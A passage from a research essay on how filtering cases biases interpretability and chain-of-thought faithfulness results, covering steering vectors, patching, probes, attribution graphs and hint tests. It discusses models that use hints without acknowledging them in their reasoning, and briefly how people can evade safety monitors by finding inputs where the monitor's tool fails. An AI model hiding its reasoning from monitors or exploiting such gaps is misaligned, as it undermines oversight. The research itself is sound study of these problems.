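where the lead is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steering worked on a question if Δ was above zero.

The average Δ across all the datasets was positive for each of the seven training-prompt formats. However, Δ was negative on 29–43% of the questions, depending on the format, which means steering made the behaviour less likely on those questions. In individual datasets the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and 50% is about what a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce.

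A negative Δ doesn't mean that the answer changed. A lead that shrinks from 3.0 to 2.9 counts as a failure, just like one that reverses.

An average can hide these failures. Suppose steering raises the lead by 2 logits on 65 questions and lowers it by 1 on 35. The average change is +0.95 logits, so the vector appears to work. If the team drops the 35 questions as method failures, the average rises to +2.

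Plotting the average against the steering strength doesn't reveal the problem either. If each question's effect is proportional to the strength, the average here rises in a straight line, from 0.95 to 1.9 when the strength doubles, while the lead on 35 of the questions keeps falling. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an undated forum post, gives a real example in which the average over a set of questions about gun rights rose smoothly with strength, but a significant fraction of the questions moved the opposite way.

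The post also describes an internal feature that seemed important for the Mary-and-John task when the author averaged over all the prompts. The feature was involved only when the giver's name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

The author recommends reporting the variance alongside the average, but warns that removing prompts until the variance is small would start to look like p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result). Braun and colleagues report the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, which is easier to interpret than a variance.

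### What predicts reliable steering

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training data that predict how well a dataset will steer. One is agreement. Each training question gives its own difference between the two sets of activations, and steering works better when these differences point in similar directions. The other is separation, or how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering direction:

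$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations along that direction, for answers that show the behaviour (+) and answers that don't (−). Suppose both distributions are bell-shaped, with means of 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, *d′* is 4 and a cut-off at zero would misclassify about 2% of the answers. If both are 2, *d′* is 1 and the cut-off would misclassify 31%.

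Braun's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests why these properties matter. A steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount in the same direction on every prompt, which is too simple for a behaviour that the model doesn't represent along one consistent direction. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations across 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions in a single model.

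A team can calculate both properties before steering, and could therefore limit its claim to behaviours with high agreement before seeing which ones worked. But the predictions are about whole datasets, so they don't identify the individual questions on which steering will backfire.

Steering results are part of the evidence that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, so publishing only the successes would also distort our understanding of how models represent concepts. On the six datasets that steered worst, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about half of the questions, and for some prompt formats the average effect was negative. If researchers published only behaviours that steer well, readers would mostly see concepts with a consistent direction and might conclude that nearly all concepts have one.

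### Successes that use the wrong mechanism

An edit to the activations may produce the expected answer by putting the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, which could switch on parts of the network that are normally idle. In that case, the result would be weak evidence of how the model works on ordinary prompts, though researchers usually infer from such results that the model normally uses the activity they edited.

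Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by planting idle parts in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The simplest kind is an extra unit that computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where *x* is the activity reaching the unit, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is a threshold slightly above the highest value of *u* · *x* on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes the activity past the threshold switches the unit on, and the unit can then push the model toward an answer.

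Liu and Chen could turn off the planted units and repeat each edit. If a successful edit stopped working with the units off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

The researchers ran 1.4 million edits on gendered pronouns and subject–verb agreement (for example, "The keys near the cabinet" takes *are*). Edits found by optimisation were the most vulnerable. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the activations so that swapping the activity along it between two prompts also swaps the answers. The training rewards only the right answer, so it will use a planted pathway if that is the easiest way to produce that answer.

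On the pronoun task, when planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, they supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81–100% of successes. With the simplest pathway in GPT-2 Small, the search succeeded on 91% of edits, and about 90% of those successes came mainly through the pathway. Keeping only the successes would therefore retain 91 of every 100 edits, but only about 9 of those 91 relied mainly on the model's own mechanism. On the agreement task, the share of successes that relied on such pathways ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 Small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

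Discarding edits that make the activations look unusual didn't work as a safeguard on the pronoun task. Two standard measures of distance from normal activity did worse than chance at identifying edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, because those edits tended to make the activations look more normal than genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen's own check uses later layers instead. It limits each unit in those layers to the range it shows when the model gives the same answer without an edit, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. They scored the check by how often it would rank a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

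The 81–100% figure comes from models in which the researchers planted the pathways, so it is not an estimate for ordinary models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard edits relied on out-of-range activity. But the check used to get the 0.8% figure would miss most wrong-mechanism successes in which units stay in range. In models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% of those in which units went out of range.

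Liu and Chen found some suspicious cases in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B. They reran the search but barred it from the direction the ordinary search had found and from the main direction of variation in the activations. On the agreement task, 49 of the 154 successes relied on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates, because an unmodified model has no planted units to turn off.

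In GPT-2 Small, penalising the search for causing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes on the pronoun task that relied on the planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%. Although its success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, the penalised search was the better guide to how the model works.

The study itself keeps only pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly with a lead of more than one logit. A weak pathway could change the answer more easily when the lead is small, so successes through the wrong mechanism may be more common among the small-lead pairs that the study dropped.

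### Choosing a layer by the size of its effect

Choosing a layer by hand can create a similar problem. Suppose a team patches each of a model's 32 layers and reports the largest effect as its result. Suppose no layer has any real effect, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The largest of 32 independent measurements will be about 10 points on average, which is twice the standard error, so it would often pass as statistically significant. If the team measured that layer again on new prompts, the expected effect would be zero.

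Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias also remains when some layers have real effects. The best-scoring layer is more likely to be one where error happened to raise the score, so its measured effect will be too large on average.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what actually caused the answer. The cause is a sentence added to each question, stating that an expert chose a particular wrong option. To avoid choosing a layer by the outcome of the intervention, Eftekharizadeh chooses it by how well it represents this cue and fixes the choice before looking at any effects. Eftekharizadeh then runs the final test only once, on separate questions. By the same principle, the experimenter may not keep raising the strength of the intervention until the text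 changes.

A less strict approach is to choose the layer by its effect on half of the prompts and measure the effect on the other half. This gives a fair estimate of the effect at that layer, but the team still shouldn't present the layer as typical.

Even when the layer is chosen properly, the measured effect may not come from the variable being studied. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the cue almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.95. Pushing the activations along it had the largest effect in the study, and the effect was larger than for random directions of similar geometry in all three repeats. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a second direction the same way but with the cue labels scrambled, so that it carried no information about which cue was present. This direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, which leaves at most 39% that could be specific to the cue.

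### Probes tested on statements the model knows

Probes can be biased by a different filter. Suppose a team wants a probe that reads from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The team writes 1,000 statements, asks the model whether each one is true, and keeps the 600 that the model classifies correctly. Training the probe on only those makes sense. If the model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then "Canberra is the capital of Australia", labelled as true, is a confusing training example.

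The filter causes trouble when the team also uses it for testing. On the 600 retained statements, the truth and the model's own answer are always the same. The team therefore can't tell whether its probe has learned to detect the truth or just the answer that the model is about to give. The two would come apart completely on the dropped statements:

| What the probe detects | Accuracy on the 600 retained | Accuracy on the 400 dropped |
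|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the model will say it is true | 100% | 0% |

A probe that detects only the model's answer, and not the correct answer, would repeat every mistake the model makes, so the team couldn't use it to catch those mistakes.

If this probe scored 95% on the 600 retained statements, its accuracy on all 1,000 could be from 57% to 97%. The team can easily measure this, because it already has the other 400 statements and their labels. It can filter the training data and still test on every statement.

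### Attribution graphs that work on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Their published examples are all successes, which they describe as existence proofs and as "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

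This selection doesn't much weaken the claim that the mechanisms exist. For example, on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of these replacements, and they tried to start the experiments only after choosing their examples. The results are therefore mostly independent of the reasons for choosing each example.

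The method used in these experiments guarantees that some internal effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed to match it.

Claims about frequency are much weaker. Suppose a quarter of the prompts give satisfying graphs, and 80% of those graphs show the model reasoning in two steps. The share of all prompts on which the model reasons in two steps could then be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

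The study's findings on poetry raise a similar problem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model finished the couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the predicted last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the end of the first line.

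Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They give two possible reasons for the other half: the tool may have missed the features, or the model may not always plan. If the tool never reports a plan that isn't there, then

$$0.5 = p \times s$$

where *p* is the share of poems in which the model plans and *s* is the share of those plans that the tool detects. If the model always plans, the tool misses half of the plans. If it plans in only half of the poems, the tool misses none. Looking at more poems with the same tool can't settle which is right, because it would only measure the 0.5 more precisely. The researchers would need another way to establish that a model is planning, so that they could check how often the tool notices.

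Failing to find a mechanism in the graphs is even weaker evidence, because the mechanism could still operate on the other prompts or be of a kind that the graphs can't show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph leaves out. Such omissions can mislead readers even when the graph counts as a success.

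One of the paper's main checks on the method also uses a filter. When the best readable network replaced some of its parts, a small 18-layer model picked the same next word as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test used only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding high-confidence words probably lowers the score, because those should be easy to match, but excluding errors may raise it, because circuits often reproduce errors less well than correct answers. The score for all words could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

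### Explanations with and without the filters

*Would this change your answer?* tests claims about how edits to a prompt change a model's behaviour, and gives results with and without its filters. In one case, Gemma-3-27B-IT had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and misstated its range in 26 of 30 responses. The claim that renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` would change this was true, since the model then made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

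The researchers gave such claims to an AI agent and asked how likely each was to be true. The agent saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions on the 1,294 filtered claims for Gemma or on all 4,433. Scores were a few points lower on the full set, which contains more claims about vague mechanisms. They were lower both with and without tools, so the comparison did not change.

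The tools helped on some claims, but on others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. A researcher who kept only the outputs that looked informative could easily put together an impressive series of examples from a tool with no overall benefit. Among the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% came with a description from the natural-language autoencoder that explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour.

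Removing the filters did change another result slightly. The researchers had also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, then compared them with Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic. The scores use a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Trained model | Lead over Opus, filtered | Lead over Opus, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 | +0.015 |
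| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.013 | +0.033 |

The filters had hidden a small advantage of the trained models. Both models were slightly but detectably ahead on the unfiltered claims, while neither difference was distinguishable from zero on the filtered ones. Most of the advantage came from claims about vague mechanisms, which the concreteness filter had removed. The main conclusions still held.

The full set had already been through some selection. Another AI model had picked out behaviours that seemed unexpected and occurred in at least 30% of responses, and the explanations had to pass a check by an AI judge. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15, so both versions leave out edits with effects between 15 and 50 points. The rerun therefore shows that the tools don't help with clear-cut cases,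 but it doesn't test them on moderate effects.

### Test sets and scores that depend on the outcome

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models to predict the results of activation patching. An explainer might predict, for example, that a patch would change the output to "Italy". Most patches don't change the output, so an explainer could do well by always predicting no change. To prevent this, the researchers selected patches so that about half changed the output.

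On this test set, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of patches on itself better than Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task, scoring 80 out of 100 versus 74 on whether the output would change. The comparison is fair because both explainers were tested on the same patches. However, the balanced set makes a prediction of change look more trustworthy than it would be in normal use.

Suppose an explainer detects 80% of the patches that change the output and wrongly predicts a change for 20% of those that don't. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, 80% of its predictions of change are right. If only 10% of patches have an effect, then among 1,000 patches it predicts 80 changes correctly and 180 wrongly, so only 31% of those predictions are right. A team can correct for this difference if it records how many patches of each kind it dropped, because it can then weight each kind by its original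 share.

Scores for counterfactual text can go wrong in a similar way. A counterfactual generator rewrites an input until the model's answer changes, in order to show what the answer depended on. Smaller edits are better, because they identify the cause more precisely. But if the answer never changes, the size of the successful edit is undefined, much like a patching score with a denominator of zero. Suppose two generators try the same 100 inputs:

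| Inputs | Words changed by generator A | Words changed by generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy ones | 2 | 3 |
| 50 hard ones | 8 | never succeeds |
| 10 very hard ones | never succeeds | never succeeds |

Generator A makes smaller edits than generator B on every input where both succeed, and it also succeeds on 50 inputs where B fails. But B looks better when each generator's edits are averaged over only its own successes, because A's average is 5.3 changed words and B's is 3. Reporting the success rates, 90% for A and 40% for B, next to the edit sizes would make this clear.

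### When the tool has to handle every input

Researchers can exclude the inputs on which their method fails, but a monitor that checks a model's responses for signs of harm can't. If its tool returns nothing for a response, the operator still has to let the response through or hold it back.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful responses when its tool works, and the tool works on 60% of all responses. If the operator lets the other responses through, the monitor catches 59% of the harmful ones, provided the tool fails equally often on harmful and harmless responses. If the tool works on only 30% of harmful responses, the monitor catches 30% of them. The operator could instead send every failure to a human reviewer, but that would be 40% of all responses. People who want to evade the monitor can also try prompts until they find some on which the tool fails.

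Steering vectors carry an additional risk as a safeguard because they have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. A vector that increases refusals on average may still make the model less likely to refuse some dangerous requests. High agreement and separation in the training data would suggest that such requests are rare, but the operator still wouldn't know which ones they are.

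## Selected cases in tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

Pan and Pan measured each model's faithfulness on every problem, then compared the score on all problems with the score on only those the model answered correctly. For their main model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, excluding the problems it got wrong raised the score from 50.7% to 58.1%.

### Problems with a known answer after every edit

If a researcher edits one step in an argument about law or history, usually no single answer should follow. Arithmetic avoids this problem. Pan and Pan generated problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, such as S1 = 3 + 4, S2 = S1 × 2 and S3 = S2 + 5, where the answer is 19. If they set S2 to 20, a program can redo the later steps and get the new answer, 25. This doesn't depend on the model's first answer, so they can still test whether a model that wrongly gave 18 for the original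 problem gets 25 for the edited one.

The model sees three versions of each problem, each as a separate prompt:

1. The original problem shows whether the model answers correctly.
2. The edited problem replaces one step with a given value, such as "S2 = 20 (given)". If the model gives the new correct answer, Pan and Pan call it compliant.
3. A placebo version contains an edit that leaves the answer unchanged, as a check on the problems themselves.

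The faithfulness score is the share of problems on which the model is compliant.

This is a loose measure of faithfulness. The model solves the edited problem without seeing the reasoning it wrote for the original, so compliance is really accuracy on a second, closely related problem. A model that makes an arithmetic slip on the edited version counts as non-compliant, even if its answer followed from the steps it wrote. Models that are good at a certain kind of problem will also tend to get both versions right, which would by itself produce a positive selection gap. The experiment is better evidence of how filtering affects a score than of whether these models rely on their written reasoning.

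### The gap in four models

GLM-5.3 attempted 1,000 problems:

| Answer to the original | Compliant | Not compliant | Total | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 299 | 216 | 515 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 1,000 | 50.7% |

The selection gap is 7.4 points. If Pan and Pan had not tested the 485 problems that GLM-5.3 got wrong, they could have said only that the full score was between 30% and 78%.

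They ran the same test on three other models:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Score, all | Score, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

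All four gaps are positive, but the intervals for two of them include zero. When Pan and Pan pooled the models, the odds of compliance were 1.7 times as high on problems the model had got right as on problems it had got wrong. The association stayed statistically significant whichever model they left out.

Part of each gap comes from counting missing or unreadable answers as non-compliant. GLM-5.3 gave 72 such answers, 41 of them on problems it got wrong, so this rule lowers the score on all problems more than the score on correct ones. Dropping the unreadable answers instead shrinks the four gaps by 0.1 to 0.8 points. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the gap falls from 6.0 to about 5.2. Its interval only just excluded zero before, so it may include zero after the change. But dropping these answers also filters the data, so neither rule is neutral.

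The results cover only arithmetic. Pan and Pan also tried logic problems, but they were too easy for the models. DeepSeek-v4-flash solved all ten it attempted, even when each contained 300 logical operations. On a third type, problems about routes through a network, GLM-5.3 gave a readable answer to only 3 of 20 edited versions.

### What might cause the gap

One likely cause is that short problems are easier in both versions. Problems with one or two operations make up 22% of the full set but 30% of those GLM-5.3 got right. The model was compliant on 84% of these short problems and 41% of the longer ones, so a filter that over-represents short problems raises the score.

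To measure this, Pan and Pan split the covariance between compliance (*A*) and correctness (*C*) using the number of operations (*D*):

$$\text{Cov}(A, C) = \text{Cov}\big(E[A \mid D],\, E[C \mid D]\big) + E\big[\text{Cov}(A, C \mid D)\big]$$

The first term comes from differences between problems of different lengths, and the second from differences between right and wrong answers on problems of the same length. For GLM-5.3, the first term accounts for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points, and nobody has explained the other 4.2.

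The 42.8% is not the share of the gap that difficulty causes. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the grouping accounted for only 26.6% of the gap. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, operation count accounts for 21.9%, but the interval, from −39% to 112%, is too wide for the estimate to be informative.

Operation count is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. On problems with 11 operations, GLM-5.3 got 30% of the originals right but was compliant on 55%. This may be because setting an intermediate value makes some earlier steps irrelevant, and long problems have more steps to skip.

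Shortcuts could also produce a gap through collider bias. Pan and Pan planted a suggested answer in the problems, correct about 70% of the time, and checked whether models copied it. They detected no copying in the main runs, but their detector flags a case only if the model's answer matches the suggestion and either the reasoning mentions the suggestion or the answer is wrong. It would miss a model that copied a correct suggestion without mentioning it.

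In a separate test, the researchers told models to rely on the suggested value. DeepSeek-v4-pro followed a wrong suggestion on all 12 problems where the researchers could check, so it got all 12 wrong. A correctness filter would have removed all of these cases, which are the study's clearest evidence of shortcut use.

Pan and Pan's simplest theory of shortcuts doesn't fit the main results. It assumes that a model is compliant exactly when it relies on its reasoning, and that this reasoning always gives the right answer. A model could then never be compliant on a problem whose original version it got wrong, but GLM-5.3 was compliant in 208 such cases. The theory also predicts gaps 6 to 12 times too large for the four models, including a gap of 48 points for GLM-5.3 instead of 7.4. It could match the results for DeepSeek-v4-flash only if the share of shortcuts were negative.

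### The simulated ranking reversal

Pan and Pan's simulated ranking reversal involves two invented models. With 10,000 problems each, their expected results would be:

| | Simulated model A | Simulated model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where it relies on its reasoning | 4,500 | 7,000 |
| Right answers | 8,038 | 249 |
| Right answers where it relies on its reasoning | 4,050 | 77 |
| Reliance before the filter | 45% | 70% |
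| Reliance after the filter | 50% | 31% |

Model B gets only 2.5% of the problems right, so it would be strange to judge it by its correct answers alone.

The reversal also depends heavily on how often reasoning gives a right answer without a shortcut, a rate Pan and Pan set at 0.1%. They compared model B with 39,999 versions of model A, and 40.6% of the comparisons reversed the ranking. When they raised this rate to 5%, the share of reversals fell to 3.6%. At 10%, only three comparisons reversed the ranking.

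Even without such extreme assumptions, a filter can change the ranking of models whose scores are close. Of the four real models, DeepSeek-v4-pro scores highest on all problems but third highest on those answered correctly. The top three are within five points before the filter and within one point after it, so this change in ranking could easily be noise.

### Filters in 18 published studies

Pan and Pan also checked 18 papers on chain-of-thought faithfulness and related topics to see which cases their results include. Two papers are the clearest examples of filtering by correctness. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts only in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used only correct chains of thought when they measured which reasoning steps matter on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.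 Both papers also contain an analysis without this restriction.

Other studies used different filters. Tutek and colleagues (2025) kept questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, even if that answer is wrong. Mittal and Arike (2026) started from chains of thought in which people had labelled every step as correct. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) and some other researchers averaged their main measures over all the reasoning they collected.

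The review shows that a paper can use different filters for different results, so labelling a whole paper as "filtered" would be misleading. Pan and Pan chose the papers instead of sampling them systematically, so the review doesn't show how common each filter is.

### Scoring only the answers that a hint changed

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) use a different filter in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. For example, the hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. They keep the question only if the model switches to the hinted option, then check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

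$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

They also adjust this score for switches that would have happened by chance. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. For the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt, 10,276 of 29,880 runs (34%) passed the filter.

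Dropping the other two-thirds is reasonable if the question is whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. When the answer stays the same, there is no change to acknowledge, so the score is undefined, just as quality of life is undefined for patients who have died. In Pan and Pan's experiment, by contrast, every problem the filter dropped had a score. Here the filter keeps exactly the cases the question is about, so the selection gap is zero for a claim about switched answers.

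The filter biases the conclusion if someone uses the score to claim that a model's reasoning is faithful 25% of the time in general. Most prompts contain no planted hint, and models often ignore the hint when there is one. The test also misses hints that affect the reasoning without changing the answer, such as one that makes a model abandon its second choice.

### Answers that changed without the hint's help

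Even for the narrow question, selecting cases where the answer changed after a hint was added can include some where the hint wasn't the cause. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that models change their answers 1–5% of the time because of randomness or small differences in wording. The hints in their study changed reasoning models' answers around 10–30% of the time.

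Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 20% of questions, including 2% of questions where it would have switched without the hint. The hint then had no influence in one in ten of the retained cases, so a model that acknowledged the hint exactly when it mattered would score 90%.

Chen and colleagues' adjustment for chance assumes that unrelated switches are spread evenly across the options. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated their test on 30 models and found that this assumption fails when the hint is correct. The test includes a correct hint only if the model got the question wrong without one. When Redwood asked such questions again, still without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of them right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Each of these switches to the right answer is also a switch to the hinted option, so a model that simply solved the problem looks as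 if it used the hint without mentioning it.

The choice of questions affects one of Redwood's main findings. All 30 models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 points. Redwood then took the questions each model had got wrong, asked each one a total of five times without the hint, and dropped any that the model ever got right. This removed about 41% of the questions and reduced the median difference to 19 points.

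The remaining 19 points may not be due to the hints either. Incorrect hints can change the answer on nearly every question, but correct hints can do so only on questions the model gets wrong without a hint. The comparison is therefore partly between ordinary and hard questions. Hard questions are also scarce. Most models had 14 to 63 of them on MMLU, and the range was 11 to 83 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

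### Comparing models that follow hints at different rates

A hint filter leaves each model with its own set of questions, as a correctness filter does. It also changes the mix of hints. In Young's study, hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key worked often and supplied 3,232 of the 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 79% of them. Hints that described the option as the model's own earlier choice supplied only 650 cases, and the models acknowledged 36% of those. The overall score of 69.7% therefore gives more weight to hints that the models tend to acknowledge. If all five kinds of hint counted equally, it would be 63.3%.

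The score also leaves out how often a model follows hints. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports this rate separately from how often a model's reasoning fails to acknowledge a hint the model followed. The two measures rank the paper's eleven models differently. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle on acknowledging them. GPT-5.5 was the least likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed but followed hints only moderately often.

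The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Dhoot and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3, an open language model, from different stages of training. After the first stage of training on example answers, the model followed 19% of hints and failed to acknowledge about 43% of those. The final version followed 10% and failed to acknowledge about 51%. The conditional score got worse, but unacknowledged hint-following, the measure that matters to someone monitoring the model, fell from about 8% of all runs to about 5%.

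Dhoot and colleagues also apply a correctness filter. For the main comparison, they give each model 60 questions that it answers correctly at least half of the time without a hint, because a model might follow a hint only when it doesn't know the answer. To measure the filter's effect, they also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. The filter roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints, which it has to decode with a calculation, and made almost no difference for simple ones. The correctness filter in Pan and Pan's experiment has the opposite effect, raising the measured rate. Dhoot and colleagues' filter also removes the hard questions, where a model has the most to gain from a hint.

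### Getting more runs through the filter

When a model rarely follows hints, the faithfulness score for its chain of thought (CoT) depends on a few unusual runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to solve this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many hints more than 85% of the time, and it warns that the remaining runs may be unrepresentative. For instance, a model might mainly use hints that it can decode without writing anything down, which would make its reasoning look less faithful than it otherwise would.

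METR addressed this by writing a prompt that pushes models to use the hints. It then studied only hints that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time, or that Qwen used 60–70% of the time. At 95%, the missing runs could change the score by at most five points, whatever the model would have written if it had used the hint.

METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. A right answer then almost certainly came from the hint, which avoids the problem that Redwood found.

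METR examined 21,272 runs with hints too complex to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps for decoding it. Counting either a mention or the decoding steps as faithful is a looser standard than Chen and colleagues use. When METR required models to mention the hint, they were not reliably faithful, even on complex hints.

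METR acknowledges that the unusual prompt, which makes models use hints, could also make them mention hints more often. The very low failure rate therefore applies to models under pressure to use a hint, and models that use one without that pressure might mention it less often.

### Disagreements about the retained cases

Even when researchers choose the right cases, their results depend on how they score them. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. A single AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges, gave a rate of 82.6%. This 13-point difference is larger than any of the selection gaps that Pan and Pan measured. The scoring method also changed the models' rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 by the second method and seventh by the first.

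Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in other respects, because any readable explanation has to omit something. They took cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

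Researchers sampled many responses to each question and counted how often at least one acknowledged the hint. For one model and one type of hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. That figure overstates how often someone monitoring the model would see an acknowledgement, because they usually see just one response. If each response had only a 10% chance of acknowledging the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time.

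Zaman and Srivastava also used a test that makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. The test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, so they had to filter for such cases on top of the hint filter. For one combination of model, dataset and hint, no cases passed both filters.

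## Statistical corrections for dropped cases

Pan and Pan's GLM-5.3 run is a good test for statistical corrections because they measured compliance on every problem, including those the model got wrong. The model was compliant on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and on 58.1% of the 515 it got right. A correction that works should start from those 515 cases and give an estimate near 50.7%.

### Running the dropped cases

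The best correction is still to run the experiment on the dropped cases, as Pan and Pan recommend whenever researchers can measure the result on every case.

If each measurement is expensive, a random sample of the dropped cases goes a long way. Suppose a team has results for the 515 correct cases and can afford to test only 50 of the 485 it dropped. On average, about 21 of those 50 would be compliant, or roughly 43%. The estimate for all 1,000 problems is then

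$$0.515 \times 58.1\% + 0.485 \times 43\% \approx 51\%$$

with a margin of error of about 6 points.

The sample of dropped cases has to be random, because picking the 50 easiest to analyse would add another selection bias. Sampling also works for cases where the method failed, if a slower method can analyse them. For example, if a tool fails on 400 prompts, a researcher could trace a random 50 of them by hand.

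The statistical methods below are for cases that are impractical to measure. Weighting, Heckman's model and worst-case bounds also assume that each dropped case has an unobserved result, so they don't help when the result is undefined.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting makes each retained case stand in for similar cases that the filter dropped. If a filter keeps one in three long prompts, each retained long prompt counts three times. With *A* = 1 for a case that shows the mechanism, and *p*(*X*) for the chance that a case with recorded facts *X* gets through the filter, the estimate is

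$$\frac{\sum_{\text{retained}} A_i / p(X_i)}{\sum_{\text{retained}} 1 / p(X_i)}$$

This is correct if the results are missing at random given the recorded facts.

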